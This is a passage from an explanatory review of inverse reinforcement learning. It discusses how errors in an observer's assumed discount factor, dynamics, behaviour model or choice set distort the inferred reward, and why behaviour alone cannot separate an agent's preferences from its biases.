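Even with anchors and bounds, a small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward, because the error grows with the delay. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and some reward 50 steps later. The later reward must be worth 13, but an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.96 infers 7.7. With a delay of 200 steps, the observer's estimate is too low by a factor of eight, even though the reward function is ordinary. The theorems don't show how large such errors will be in a given problem, since they apply equally to delays of one step and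 200. An observer could estimate the size of the error by repeating the inference with several plausible discount factors and comparing the results.

The discount factor also matters less when the agent has fewer rewards to trade off. Skalse and Abate note that if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best, so getting it wrong does no harm.

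### When the observer has the wrong map

An observer with the wrong transition function faces much the same problem as one who applies a correctly inferred reward in a town with different dynamics. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. When the robot tries to move right, it moves directly right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way.

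Two different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour on this grid. The first gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any move that ends further left. The second gives −1 for a move directly right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both give 0 for moves straight up or down. On the slippery grid, the robot behaves identically under both because the average rewards are the same: 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down. If the observer believes that the robot always goes exactly where it aims, the observer will conclude that going right is best under the first reward function and going left is best under the second.

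As with the discount factor, an observer who restricts the reward avoids the reversal but can still make an ordinary mistake. Suppose the courier doesn't mind mud at all, but it is so sticky that she needs two attempts on average to leave each muddy square. The park then takes her six steps on average, the same as the road, so she uses each route half the time. An observer who assumes she never gets stuck counts only four steps through the park. To explain why she uses both routes equally, he infers a mud penalty of 1, when the true penalty is zero.

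The observer could try to learn the dynamics from the same behaviour. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) do this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, for demonstrations that contain too few examples of what each action leads to. The agent's choices are also evidence about the dynamics, since an agent that knows its environment avoids actions with bad outcomes. In tests on an artificial MDP and a transfer task, estimating rewards and dynamics together made both estimates more accurate.

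Estimating the reward and the dynamics jointly can also confuse one with the other. An agent may head for a place because it values what is there, or because it wrongly expects to get there easily. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that fitting the data alone raises the estimated reward for the expert's actions and also makes the estimate of where those actions lead too optimistic. Separating reward from dynamics requires a prior or some other constraint on the dynamics.

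Ghosal and colleagues tested both kinds of error with simulated demonstrators. Some planned with a different discount factor from the robot's, and others with distorted transition probabilities that made good outcomes seem more or less likely than they were. The robot did not model either error and could adjust only β.

Fitting β reduced the regret for demonstrators with a different discount factor, possibly because a short-sighted person responds weakly to distant rewards and so can look like a careless one. Fitting β didn't help with distorted probabilities, and regret grew as the distortion increased. Even for the short-sighted demonstrators, the robot often did much worse than one that knew their true discount factor. When that factor was as low as 0.1, many different reward functions explained the behaviour almost equally well, so the robot could choose the wrong one and still fit the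 behaviour well.

### Can behaviour reveal the discount factor?

Skalse and Abate point out that researchers have often tried to measure how steeply people discount the future and have produced a fairly wide range of estimates. An observer therefore can't look up the right value.

The observer also can't work out the discount factor from one agent in one environment if the reward can take any form. The reward function α log π(a | s), which is higher for actions the courier is more likely to take, fits her behaviour at every discount factor. Under this reward, every square has a future value of zero once the entropy bonus is included, so changing the discount factor doesn't change her behaviour.

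Several agents who share a reward function provide more evidence about it than one agent does. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts who share a reward function but have different discount factors, such as intensive care doctors, some of whom take patients off ventilators sooner than others. They show that, under the maximum-causal-entropy model, if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits all the experts or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may not be the true one.

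The two couriers at the café illustrate the second possibility. They revealed the reward to an observer who knew their discount factors. If the true rewards are 9 for entering and −10 for leaving, the detour is worth 0 to the first courier and 4 to the second. An observer who assumes 0.8 instead of 0.9 for the first courier, and correctly assumes 0.5 for the second, solves a + 0.8b = 0 and a + 0.5b = 4, where a is the reward for entering and b the reward for leaving. The solution is about 10.7 for entering and −13.3 for leaving. These values fit both couriers perfectly, so the observer can't detect the mistake from the data.

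Wrong discount factors are easier to detect in a larger environment. Each additional expert adds one unknown discount factor but also a choice in every state, so wrong discount factors tend to leave no reward function that fits all the choices. In their experiments with more than two experts, Yao and colleagues found that only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any shared reward function. They conclude that the data can often identify both the discount factors and the reward. This requires the experts to share a reward function, which in the paper's set-up depends only on the state. If one doctor removes the ventilator sooner because she worries more about infection, the method would have to treat the difference as impatience.

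If the aim is only to imitate an expert, the true discount factor may not be the best one to use. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) ran two IRL algorithms on four kinds of simulated grid where the expert's discount factor was 0.99. They counted an error for each state in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. For every amount of data they tried, the discount factor that gave the fewest errors was below 0.99.

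The proposed explanation is overfitting. With a high discount factor, different rewards can produce many different optimal policies, so a learner with few demonstrations can match all the demonstrations and still act wrongly in situations they don't cover. A lower discount factor rules out many of these policies, but it also makes the learner ignore distant rewards that the expert cares about.

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the lost value, in which one of these effects grows and the other shrinks as the learner's discount factor rises towards the true one. The bound is too loose to help choose a discount factor. If the true discount factor is 0.99 and the learner uses 0.9, the second effect alone allows a loss of 90 times the largest possible reward per step, while the total discounted reward of any policy is at most 100 times that reward.

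The learner can instead choose the discount factor by cross-validation. It tries 20 values, fits a reward to 80% of the demonstrations with each, and keeps the value that best predicts the other 20%. In experiments, the resulting policies were almost as good as the best the learner could have found from the same demonstrations. But this method only tests how well each value predicts the expert's actions in the same environment, and with few demonstrations the chosen value can be well below the expert's own discount factor. It is therefore not an estimate of the expert's patience, and predicting actions well doesn't show that the inferred reward is close to the true one.

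## How accurate must the model of the agent's behaviour be?

An observer with the right discount factor, rationality parameter and map can still misread an agent if the behaviour model has the wrong form. Skalse and Abate think some error of this kind is unavoidable. A full account of how preferences turn into behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Most IRL methods instead assume some form of noisy optimality. In practice, it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward.

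### A short-sighted walker

Suppose a walker can collect one of two prizes. The near prize is three steps away and worth 1 to her, and the far prize is six steps away and worth 4. She plans only four steps ahead, so she never considers the far prize and always heads for the near one.

An observer who uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1 initially considers two possibilities equally likely, the true values and the same values swapped. Under the true values, where the far prize is worth 4, a Boltzmann-rational walker would choose the near one only 5% of the time. Seeing her choose it once raises his confidence in the swapped values from 50% to 95%, and after three such walks the odds in their favour are about 8,100 to 1. Assuming a lower β only delays the mistake. With β = 0.1, he reaches the same odds after 30 walks.

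The Boltzmann model assumes that mistakes are random and independent, and that the more reward a mistake loses, the rarer it is. Under that assumption, someone who makes the same choice every day, even though it seems to lose her a lot of reward, must want what she gets. An observer who knew that she looks only four steps ahead would expect her to take the near prize either way, so he would stay at 50%. He would learn nothing about the far prize, but that is better than being confident and wrong.

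Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much this kind of mistake worsens reward inference. They simulated eight biases, including Boltzmann noise, by altering the Bellman update, the equation that computes a state's value from the immediate reward and the value of what comes next. For example, shortening the planning horizon makes an agent short-sighted, and inflating the probability of good outcomes makes it optimistic. The agents acted in 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. An observer watched up to 30 steps and updated its beliefs about the reward by Bayes' rule. The score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gives the true reward, so lower is better.

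When the observer assumed Boltzmann noise but the agent had some other bias, his log loss could be worse than if he had kept his prior. This happens to the walker's observer, whose log loss rises from 0.69 before he sees anything to about 9 after three walks. Assuming the wrong model raised the loss by much more than the loss varied between correctly modelled biases.

### A known bias can help

For seven of the eight biases, Chan and colleagues found at least one setting in which an observer who knew the bias learned more about the agent's reward than they would have from a perfect planner. Chan and colleagues had expected the perfect planner to reveal the most. With 30 steps of behaviour, optimistic agents revealed the most, followed by agents who acted as though they had little control over what happened.

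A biased agent can reveal more about its reward than a perfect planner, because its behaviour can change with the reward when a perfect planner's would not. In one gridworld, a perfect planner walks around a hole to reach a prize worth 4, whether a smaller prize nearby is worth 1 or nothing. An agent that looks five steps ahead takes the smaller prize if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth nothing. An observer who knows how far ahead the agent looks can therefore infer the smaller prize's value from the agent's choice.

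The same thing happened in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge between two others. The four candidate rewards differed in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four, and the observer's log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for someone who had seen nothing. With a horizon of three steps, drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, and the log loss fell to 0.690. A second method, which estimates the reward weights directly, also did better with the shorter horizon. Its estimates had a cosine similarity to the true weights of 0.999 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.350 for the longer horizon, though its search started from the true weights.

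These gains depend on knowing the bias, and many settings made inference harder, especially extreme ones. The model doesn't have to be exact, though. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. An observer who modelled a short horizon as a low discount factor, or the reverse, often did much better too.

All of these agents were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that in an experiment with people, the experimenters wouldn't know each person's true reward, so they would have to infer it before they could check anyone else's inference.

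### A tiny change in behaviour, a large error in the reward

Simulations can show that some wrong models do harm, but not how accurate a model must be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two general theorems on this question, one discouraging and one encouraging. Both concern an observer who picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most probable under the observer's model of the agent.

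The discouraging theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any behaviour model and any finite set of observed actions, there is an agent that matches the model as closely as you like, in every state and under every reward, but whose reward parameters the observer gets badly wrong. The squared distance between the inferred and true parameters is more than half the largest possible.

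In a simplified version of the construction, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether she prefers low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). The observer sees her pick 0.99 and infers that θ is near 1. But when θ is near 0, and only then, she is a billion times more likely than the observer's model predicts to pick a number within a tiny interval around 0.99. If the interval is a millionth of a billionth wide, she lands in it less than once in a million tries, so her overall behaviour is almost exactly what the model predicts. Yet an observer who knew about this quirk would conclude from the 0.99 that θ is near 0.

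Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice. The proof constructs the agent after the data are fixed, with quirks exactly where the observed actions are. The theorem requires each observed action to be the agent's single most likely one, but this is a weak safeguard against freak data when actions are continuous, because a very narrow peak can be the highest point of the distribution and still contain almost none of the probability.

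### When a better model guarantees a better reward

The encouraging theorem measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each choice the agent makes, take the logarithm of how much more probable it was under her true policy than under the assumed one, and average over her choices. The theorem averages this over the states she visits, under her true reward. Then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

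The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a reward parameter, to bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. Hong and colleagues assume this for both the true policy and the observer's model. They also assume that the true reward fits the data better than any other reward under the agent's true policy, so their analysis does not cover partial identifiability or unlucky samples.

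Suppose the observer has unlimited data, and let d be the distance between his estimate and the true parameters. Because of the curvature, the true parameters fit the behaviour worse than his estimate does, by at least (c/2)d². This gap is at most the divergence, since no estimate can predict the agent better than her own policy does. So (c/2)d² is at most the divergence, and multiplying by 2/c gives the bound.

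In the courier example, the error bound depends heavily on c. With a mud penalty of w = 2, the Boltzmann model predicts that she takes the road 88% of the time. Suppose some quirk makes it 85%, a divergence of about 0.004. If the observer considers only penalties between 0 and 3, c is about 0.07 and his estimate can be off by at most 0.35. He infers 1.87, which is off by 0.13. If he considers penalties up to 5, c falls to about 0.0013 and the bound rises to 2.5, half the range. A courier with w = 5 takes the road 99.97% of the time, so her choices hardly change with w, and the curve is nearly flat there.

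When one choice leads to another, the curve may not bend downwards. Suppose that going up leads to a fork with one prize worth θ and another worth 10 − θ, while staying put is worth 6. Going up is then better only if θ is below 4 or above 6. If a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 goes up 88% of the time, θ could be 2 or 8. If other evidence slightly favours 2, a small bias in her behaviour can move the best fit to 8. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid with this structure as a counterexample, but report that many natural biases satisfy the condition. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that nobody has shown it to hold in typical cases.

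Hong and colleagues tested the prediction in three settings:

- On three eight-by-four grids, the agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or make a dangerous trip past lava to a goal worth 3. Its moves went astray 30% of the time. The simulated agents either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too steeply, and the observer had to infer the value of the goal.
- In the video game Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged the effect of their engines, and others hadn't finished learning to fly.
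- Ten people played a version of Lunar Lander with simpler controls. The researchers trained a policy to imitate their pooled play and treated it as the true human policy. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's model was a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal one.

In all three settings, a small divergence went with a small error in the reward, and the error shrank as the observer's model approached the true policy. This is good evidence that ordinary biases don't behave like the billion-fold quirk. But the observer had only one unknown number to infer each time, so potential shaping and most other sources of ambiguity could not arise. In the experiment with people, the observer's model was also improved by mixing in more and more of the right answer, which psychologists can't do when they try to improve a model of human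 behaviour.

### Why the theorems don't contradict each other

Skalse and Abate reached much more pessimistic conclusions in the same period. They found that the assumption of perfect optimality is the least robust to misspecification. They prove that an observer who makes this assumption can't tolerate any misspecification, even if he only wants to know which policies are best. He takes the agent's actions to be exactly the set of best actions, so if the agent departs from that rule at all, he infers the wrong set of best actions for at least one reward function.

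By the same standard, the Boltzmann model doesn't have to match the agent's exact probabilities. It correctly identifies the best policies for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This is why it works for careless agents but fails for the short-sighted walker, who usually makes the worse choice.

Skalse and Abate also prove a more restrictive result about perturbations, where the observer's model is close to the agent's true behaviour whatever her reward function. The observer can rely on such a model only if reward functions that rank policies very differently also produce clearly different behaviour. No behaviour model meets this requirement if it is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour. The Boltzmann and causal-entropy models are both continuous.

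Suppose the road is better than the park by 0.01. With β = 1, the courier takes the road 50.25% of the time. If the park is better by 0.01, she takes the road 49.75% of the time. So if her behaviour departs from the model by half a percentage point, the observer can reverse the ranking, which gives a STARC distance of 1, the largest possible.

If preferences this weak don't matter, the observer can rule them out by assuming a lower limit on the part of the reward that affects choices. A lower limit on the size of the whole reward function isn't enough, because potential shaping can make a reward function as large as you like without affecting any choice. Suppose the observer knows that one of two routes is better by at least 0.5. Under the model, the courier takes the better route at least 62% of the time, so the observer still ranks the routes correctly if the courier's actual rate differs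 from the model's by less than 12 percentage points. With three or more routes, the observer also needs an upper limit, because a courier with very strong preferences takes the worse routes too rarely for the observer to compare them.

| | Hong and colleagues, discouraging | Hong and colleagues, encouraging | Skalse and Abate, perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Any finite set of continuous actions | Average over data sets | The agent's exact policy, with finitely many actions |
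| Model's error | Tiny for every state and reward | Average over visited states, under the true reward | Tiny for every reward |
| Rewards allowed | One best fit, no log-concavity | One best fit, strong log-concavity | All, or at least all of some fixed size |
| Reward error | Squared distance between parameters | Squared distance between parameters | STARC distance |
| Conclusion | Can exceed half the maximum | At most 2/c times the model's error | Can come arbitrarily close to a full reversal |

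Much of the disagreement comes from measuring reward error differently. In the 0.01 example, the two reward functions are almost identical as lists of numbers, so Hong and colleagues would count the mistake as tiny. The courier also loses only 0.01 by taking the wrong route. But that is all she had at stake, and the STARC distance reflects the loss as a share of what was at stake. Hong and colleagues chose their measure because the observer may not know where he will use the reward, and in some environments even small differences lead to large losses.

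The other big difference is between typical and worst cases. Like the theorems about the discount factor, the perturbation result concerns only the worst pair of reward functions. An observer with good reason to restrict the reward to a few meaningful parameters is closer to the situation Hong and colleagues describe. The encouraging theorem gives no guarantee if the reward could take any form.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the error in a third way, by how much value the expert loses through her mistakes. It assumes that a single reward function close to the true one explains what she does in every environment. An expert who is somewhat more or less random than the learner assumes can meet this condition, and the bound on her loss grows with the square of the mismatch. The short-sighted walker doesn't, because she seems to prefer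 the near prize but would take the far one if a shortcut brought it within four steps.

### Options the agent never considered

A behaviour model also includes an assumption about which options the agent had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

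An observer who is wrong about the agent's options can infer the opposite of her real preference. Suppose a walker dislikes mud and knows of two equally long routes, one with four muddy squares and one with five. She takes the one with four. The observer starts out thinking it equally likely that each muddy square is worth −1 or +1 to her, and he uses β = 1.

| Routes the observer thinks she considered (muddy squares) | Probability that she dislikes mud |
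|---|---|
| 4 or 5 (correct) | 73% |
| 0, 2 or 4 | 2% |
| Every number from 0 to 8 | 50% |

In the second row, she seems to have picked the muddiest route available, so the observer concludes that she likes mud. The third row also includes routes she had never heard of, some of them muddier than hers, so her choice no longer looks extreme.

Freedman and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrators on four 20-by-20 grids with lava. They drew the demonstrator's options and the robot's assumptions about them at random, with 24 cases of each kind of mismatch. Regret here means the reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the demonstrator's real options, so it can be negative.

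| Who had the best option | Robot's assumed set of options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets contained it | Too small | 0.04 |
| Both sets contained it | Too large | −0.04 |
| Both sets contained it | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's set contained it | Too large | 0.228 |
| Only the robot's set contained it | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mismatches made no difference. The last row's mean comes largely from a few cases of very high regret, up to 24.7. The mismatch in that row is the only kind in which the demonstrator's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set, like the muddiest route above.

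The first two rows mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the demonstrator would make the same choice from either set, swapping the two sets turns every loss into an equal gain. The expected regret, averaged over both kinds of error, is therefore zero.

They suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options. This is a sensible default, but it can go badly when the person overlooked the best option. In another experiment, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "finish". Every such path was long and crossed lava. The robot's only wrong assumption was a small and natural one. It assumed that she had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so it drew the wrong conclusion from her choice and had a regret of 0.666.

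An observer can also be wrong about what the agent knew, as when the courier avoids a wet path and the observer never learns that it rained. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in records of real decisions, such as medical ones. Its method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. An analyst can then judge whether missing information is a plausible explanation for actions that looked suboptimal.

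### Learning from demonstrators who are all imperfect

Another approach is to assume only a limit on how much value people lose through their mistakes, without modelling how they make them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take this approach with several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. For each demonstrator, the observer assumes an upper limit on how much value she loses compared with behaving optimally. He then keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's loss is within her limit.

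For example, suppose two couriers share the same mud penalty w, and each loses at most 1 by her choice of route. The first takes the road, which costs 6, while the park costs 4 + 2w. Her loss is at most 1 only if w is at least 0.5. The second takes the park, so w can be at most 1.5. Neither bound depends on why the couriers choose as they do. The true prize values also stay in the set for the short-sighted walker, provided that the observer allows her a loss of at least 3.

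Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how close this set comes to the one an optimal demonstrator would give. The first applies if some weighted average of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal and the stated limits on their losses are small. The second can hold even if all the demonstrators are poor, as long as there are enough of them to rule out every wrong reward together. But it also requires the stated limits to be close to the actual losses of the demonstrators who rule out the wrong rewards, so setting those limits too high would weaken the guarantee.

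The researchers tested the method on 20-by-20 grids with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and otherwise walked as if there were none. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible score under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the average shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For maximum entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. This is because that method tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and nearly all of them walked past nearly all of the portals.

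Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. They measured how often the learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above one with at most one wrong call. With all five demonstrators, their method did so 75% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

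The method still leaves the observer with many reward functions to choose from. A constant reward is always among them, and it would have scored a perfect zero on the portal test. Kim and colleagues avoid it by choosing the candidate that most favours the demonstrators over some policy known to be bad.

Someone also has to supply the limits on the demonstrators' losses. If a limit is too low, the method may discard the true reward, as it would if the observer allowed the short-sighted walker a loss of only 1. If all the limits are too high, the method discards almost no rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. They list a more principled way of choosing the limits as future work.

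## Can an agent's reward and its biases be learned together?

So far, the observer has had to choose a behaviour model before inferring a reward, and a wrong choice can leave him confident of the wrong answer. With enough data, perhaps he could learn the model as well. He would watch the courier in many towns and all kinds of weather, and infer both what she wants and what mistakes she makes in pursuing it.

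Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine both an agent's reward and its biases, however much of it an observer sees. They also argue that choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour doesn't solve the problem.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all her biases and mistakes. Her policy is then

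π = p(R)

Perfect optimality and Boltzmann rationality are both planners, and so is looking only four steps ahead.

They assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. He can predict everything she does, so he learns nothing from further observation. He still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward. When the planner is known, observing her in a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity about the reward, but here it adds nothing because the policy already covers every environment.

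Their theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy.

Suppose the courier walks through the park on dry mornings and along the road on wet ones. The natural explanation is that she dislikes mud and otherwise prefers the shorter walk. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate explanations that fit any policy, including hers.

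| Explanation | Reward for the route she takes | Reward for the other route | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Park when dry, road when wet, whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Lowest immediate reward |

All three predict her walks perfectly, but they imply very different things about how a robot should help her. Under the first, nothing the robot does matters to her. Under the second, she already does the best she can. Under the third, she gets every choice wrong, so the robot should send her through the mud on wet mornings.

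A Bayesian observer might hope to avoid this by considering many planners at once. The probability of her policy given a reward is then

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p

This requires a prior over planners, P(p), and her behaviour can't provide one. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that, given R, does what p would do given −R. If the prior gives p and −p the same probability, then R and −R explain every policy equally well, so observing her behaviour never changes the odds between them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be without a further premise.

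### How badly could the robot do?

If the robot can't learn the reward, it might still look for a policy that limits the damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that shows a limit to how well this can work. Whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

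The reason is that a policy can't do well under both a reward function and its negative. Whatever it gains under R it loses under −R, so

regret under R + regret under −R = largest possible regret under R

At least one of the two must therefore be at least half the total. For example, suppose the robot chooses between two routes for the courier, each worth between −1 and 1 to her. Its regret is largest, at 2, when it picks a route worth −1 and the other is worth 1. A robot that always picks the road could have a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no policy can guarantee less.

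This is a worst-case bound, and the argument depends on −R being a candidate whenever R is. An observer who assumes that nobody likes mud can do better, but he can't get that assumption from her behaviour, which fits both possibilities.

### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler hypotheses doesn't rule out the degenerate explanations, even though these look contrived and such a preference usually eliminates results of this kind. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object.

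Suppose the shortest program for the courier's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Any planner-reward pair that explains the policy becomes a program for it once we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. A short addition also turns a program for the policy into a degenerate pair, such as one whose planner ignores the reward and simply follows the policy. If that addition also takes 100 bits, each degenerate pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long, which is at most 200 bits longer than the shortest possible pair.

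The same reasoning applies to the natural explanation, (p, R), and its reverse, (−p, −R), in which the courier loves mud and always picks the route she likes least. A program for the first needs only a few more instructions to produce the second, so simplicity gives little reason to choose between a plausible reward function and its opposite.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Requiring only the reward to be simple favours the indifferent explanation, whose reward is zero everywhere, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy one. If the planner and the reward must be about equally complex, the observer can combine the two explanations, treating the courier as indifferent on dry mornings and greedy on wet ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that penalise slow programs, but the indifferent explanation runs about as fast as the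 policy, so it scores well on those too.

### How solid is the simplicity argument?

The theorem that any reward fits any policy is beyond dispute, but the argument about simplicity depends on some less rigorous steps. One is the choice of programming language, which affects the length of programs. Someone could design a language in which the true planner and reward have the code "0" and every other pair has an enormously long code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, which they define as one where the conversions above add at most c bits, for some c that seems intuitively small. Their proof needs exactly this property, so much of their result follows from the definition. The definition still describes ordinary programming languages fairly well, since picking the largest of several numbers takes only a few lines in them.

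A more serious difficulty is that a few extra bits can greatly reduce a pair's probability. Armstrong and Mindermann treat two pairs as comparably complex if their lengths differ by no more than c. A standard simplicity prior, however, halves the probability for every extra bit, so if the double negation adds ten bits, the prior favours the original pair by about 1,000 to 1. But the language determines which pair is longer. Control engineers usually write down cost functions and minimise them. In a language built for that purpose, the shortest program might minimise a function that is high for mud, and an observer who read that function as a reward would conclude that she loves mud. Because all the compatible pairs make the same predictions, more data can't outweigh the choice of language, as it eventually does in most scientific problems.

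The least certain step is the claim that a reasonable explanation of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture, and give three arguments for it:

- Human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to explain such details.
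- People disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which gambles are rational after hearing arguments.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple method of separating preferences from mistakes for a very long time, without success.

The first and third arguments show only that the reasonable explanation is complicated. The policy is complicated too, since a human brain produces it. If the brain contains something like a reward and a planner, the shortest program for the policy may work by running them. The degenerate pairs would then contain that program plus something extra, making them slightly longer than the reasonable pair. The third argument would also count against using simplicity in physics, where people have searched just as long and a list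 of everything that happens could replace the laws of nature.

The second argument is better. A reasonable explanation determines how much the courier loses through her mistakes in every situation, while her policy specifies only what she does. If people with different backgrounds would disagree about those losses given the same policy, the explanation contains information that the policy lacks, and a program for it has to be longer. However, nobody has shown that this information can't be computed easily from the shortest program for the policy. So simplicity might be enough, but only by a margin of a few bits, which nobody can calculate and which depends on the choice of programming language.

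### Assumptions that observation can't supply

People judge each other's preferences and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations, and that these don't come from observation. They call them normative assumptions. One example is that people usually do fairly well by their own standards, which rules out the anti-greedy explanation.

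The choice of assumptions has practical consequences. Suppose someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. She may like the product, or the advertisement may have overridden her judgement. Both explanations can fit everything she does, but a recommendation system built on the first will count the manipulation as helping her.

*Preferences as an instinctive stance* relates this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent to predict what it will do. We can judge that stance by how well it predicts. But someone who attributes preferences in order to satisfy them needs more than good predictions, because the degenerate explanations also predict behaviour perfectly.

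Looking inside the agent can provide evidence that behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only four tens could beat, and she calls even though Bob has been betting very confidently. She may want to win money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If we could read the procedure she follows, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would need to know which part of the procedure represents the cards, which is hard to establish in a brain. Watching her play a hand in which she can see Bob's cards would also help, but only if we assume that she wants the same thing and plans the same way in both hands.

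### Inferring specific biases along with preferences

The observer can make the problem manageable by considering only a few planners. For example, suppose he is watching the short-sighted walker, who always takes the near prize because the far one is more than four steps away. He doesn't know whether she looks four steps ahead or much further, or which prize is worth 4 to her and which is worth 1. He starts by treating all four combinations as equally likely, and assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 about the prizes she can see. He first watches her take the near prize. Then someone opens a shortcut that brings the far prize within four steps, and she takes the far prize.

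| Planner | Prize worth 4 | After the first walk | After both walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks four steps ahead | Far | 33% | 87% |
| Looks four steps ahead | Near | 33% | 4% |
| Looks further ahead | Far | 2% | 4% |
| Looks further ahead | Near | 32% | 4% |

Two walks are enough to make him fairly confident of both her bias and her preference. This works because he assumes she plans the same way in both places, and because his list of planners is short. If he added the double negation of each combination to the list, the 87% would split evenly between the correct explanation and its reverse, and he could not tell them apart from any number of further walks.

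*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) takes this approach with a larger family of planners. Its agents can have false beliefs, choose noisily and discount the future hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how steep the discounting is. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 in 30 days is worth 3.2 now and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.4, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 55, so it takes the $100. A naive agent doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated one does and plans around it.

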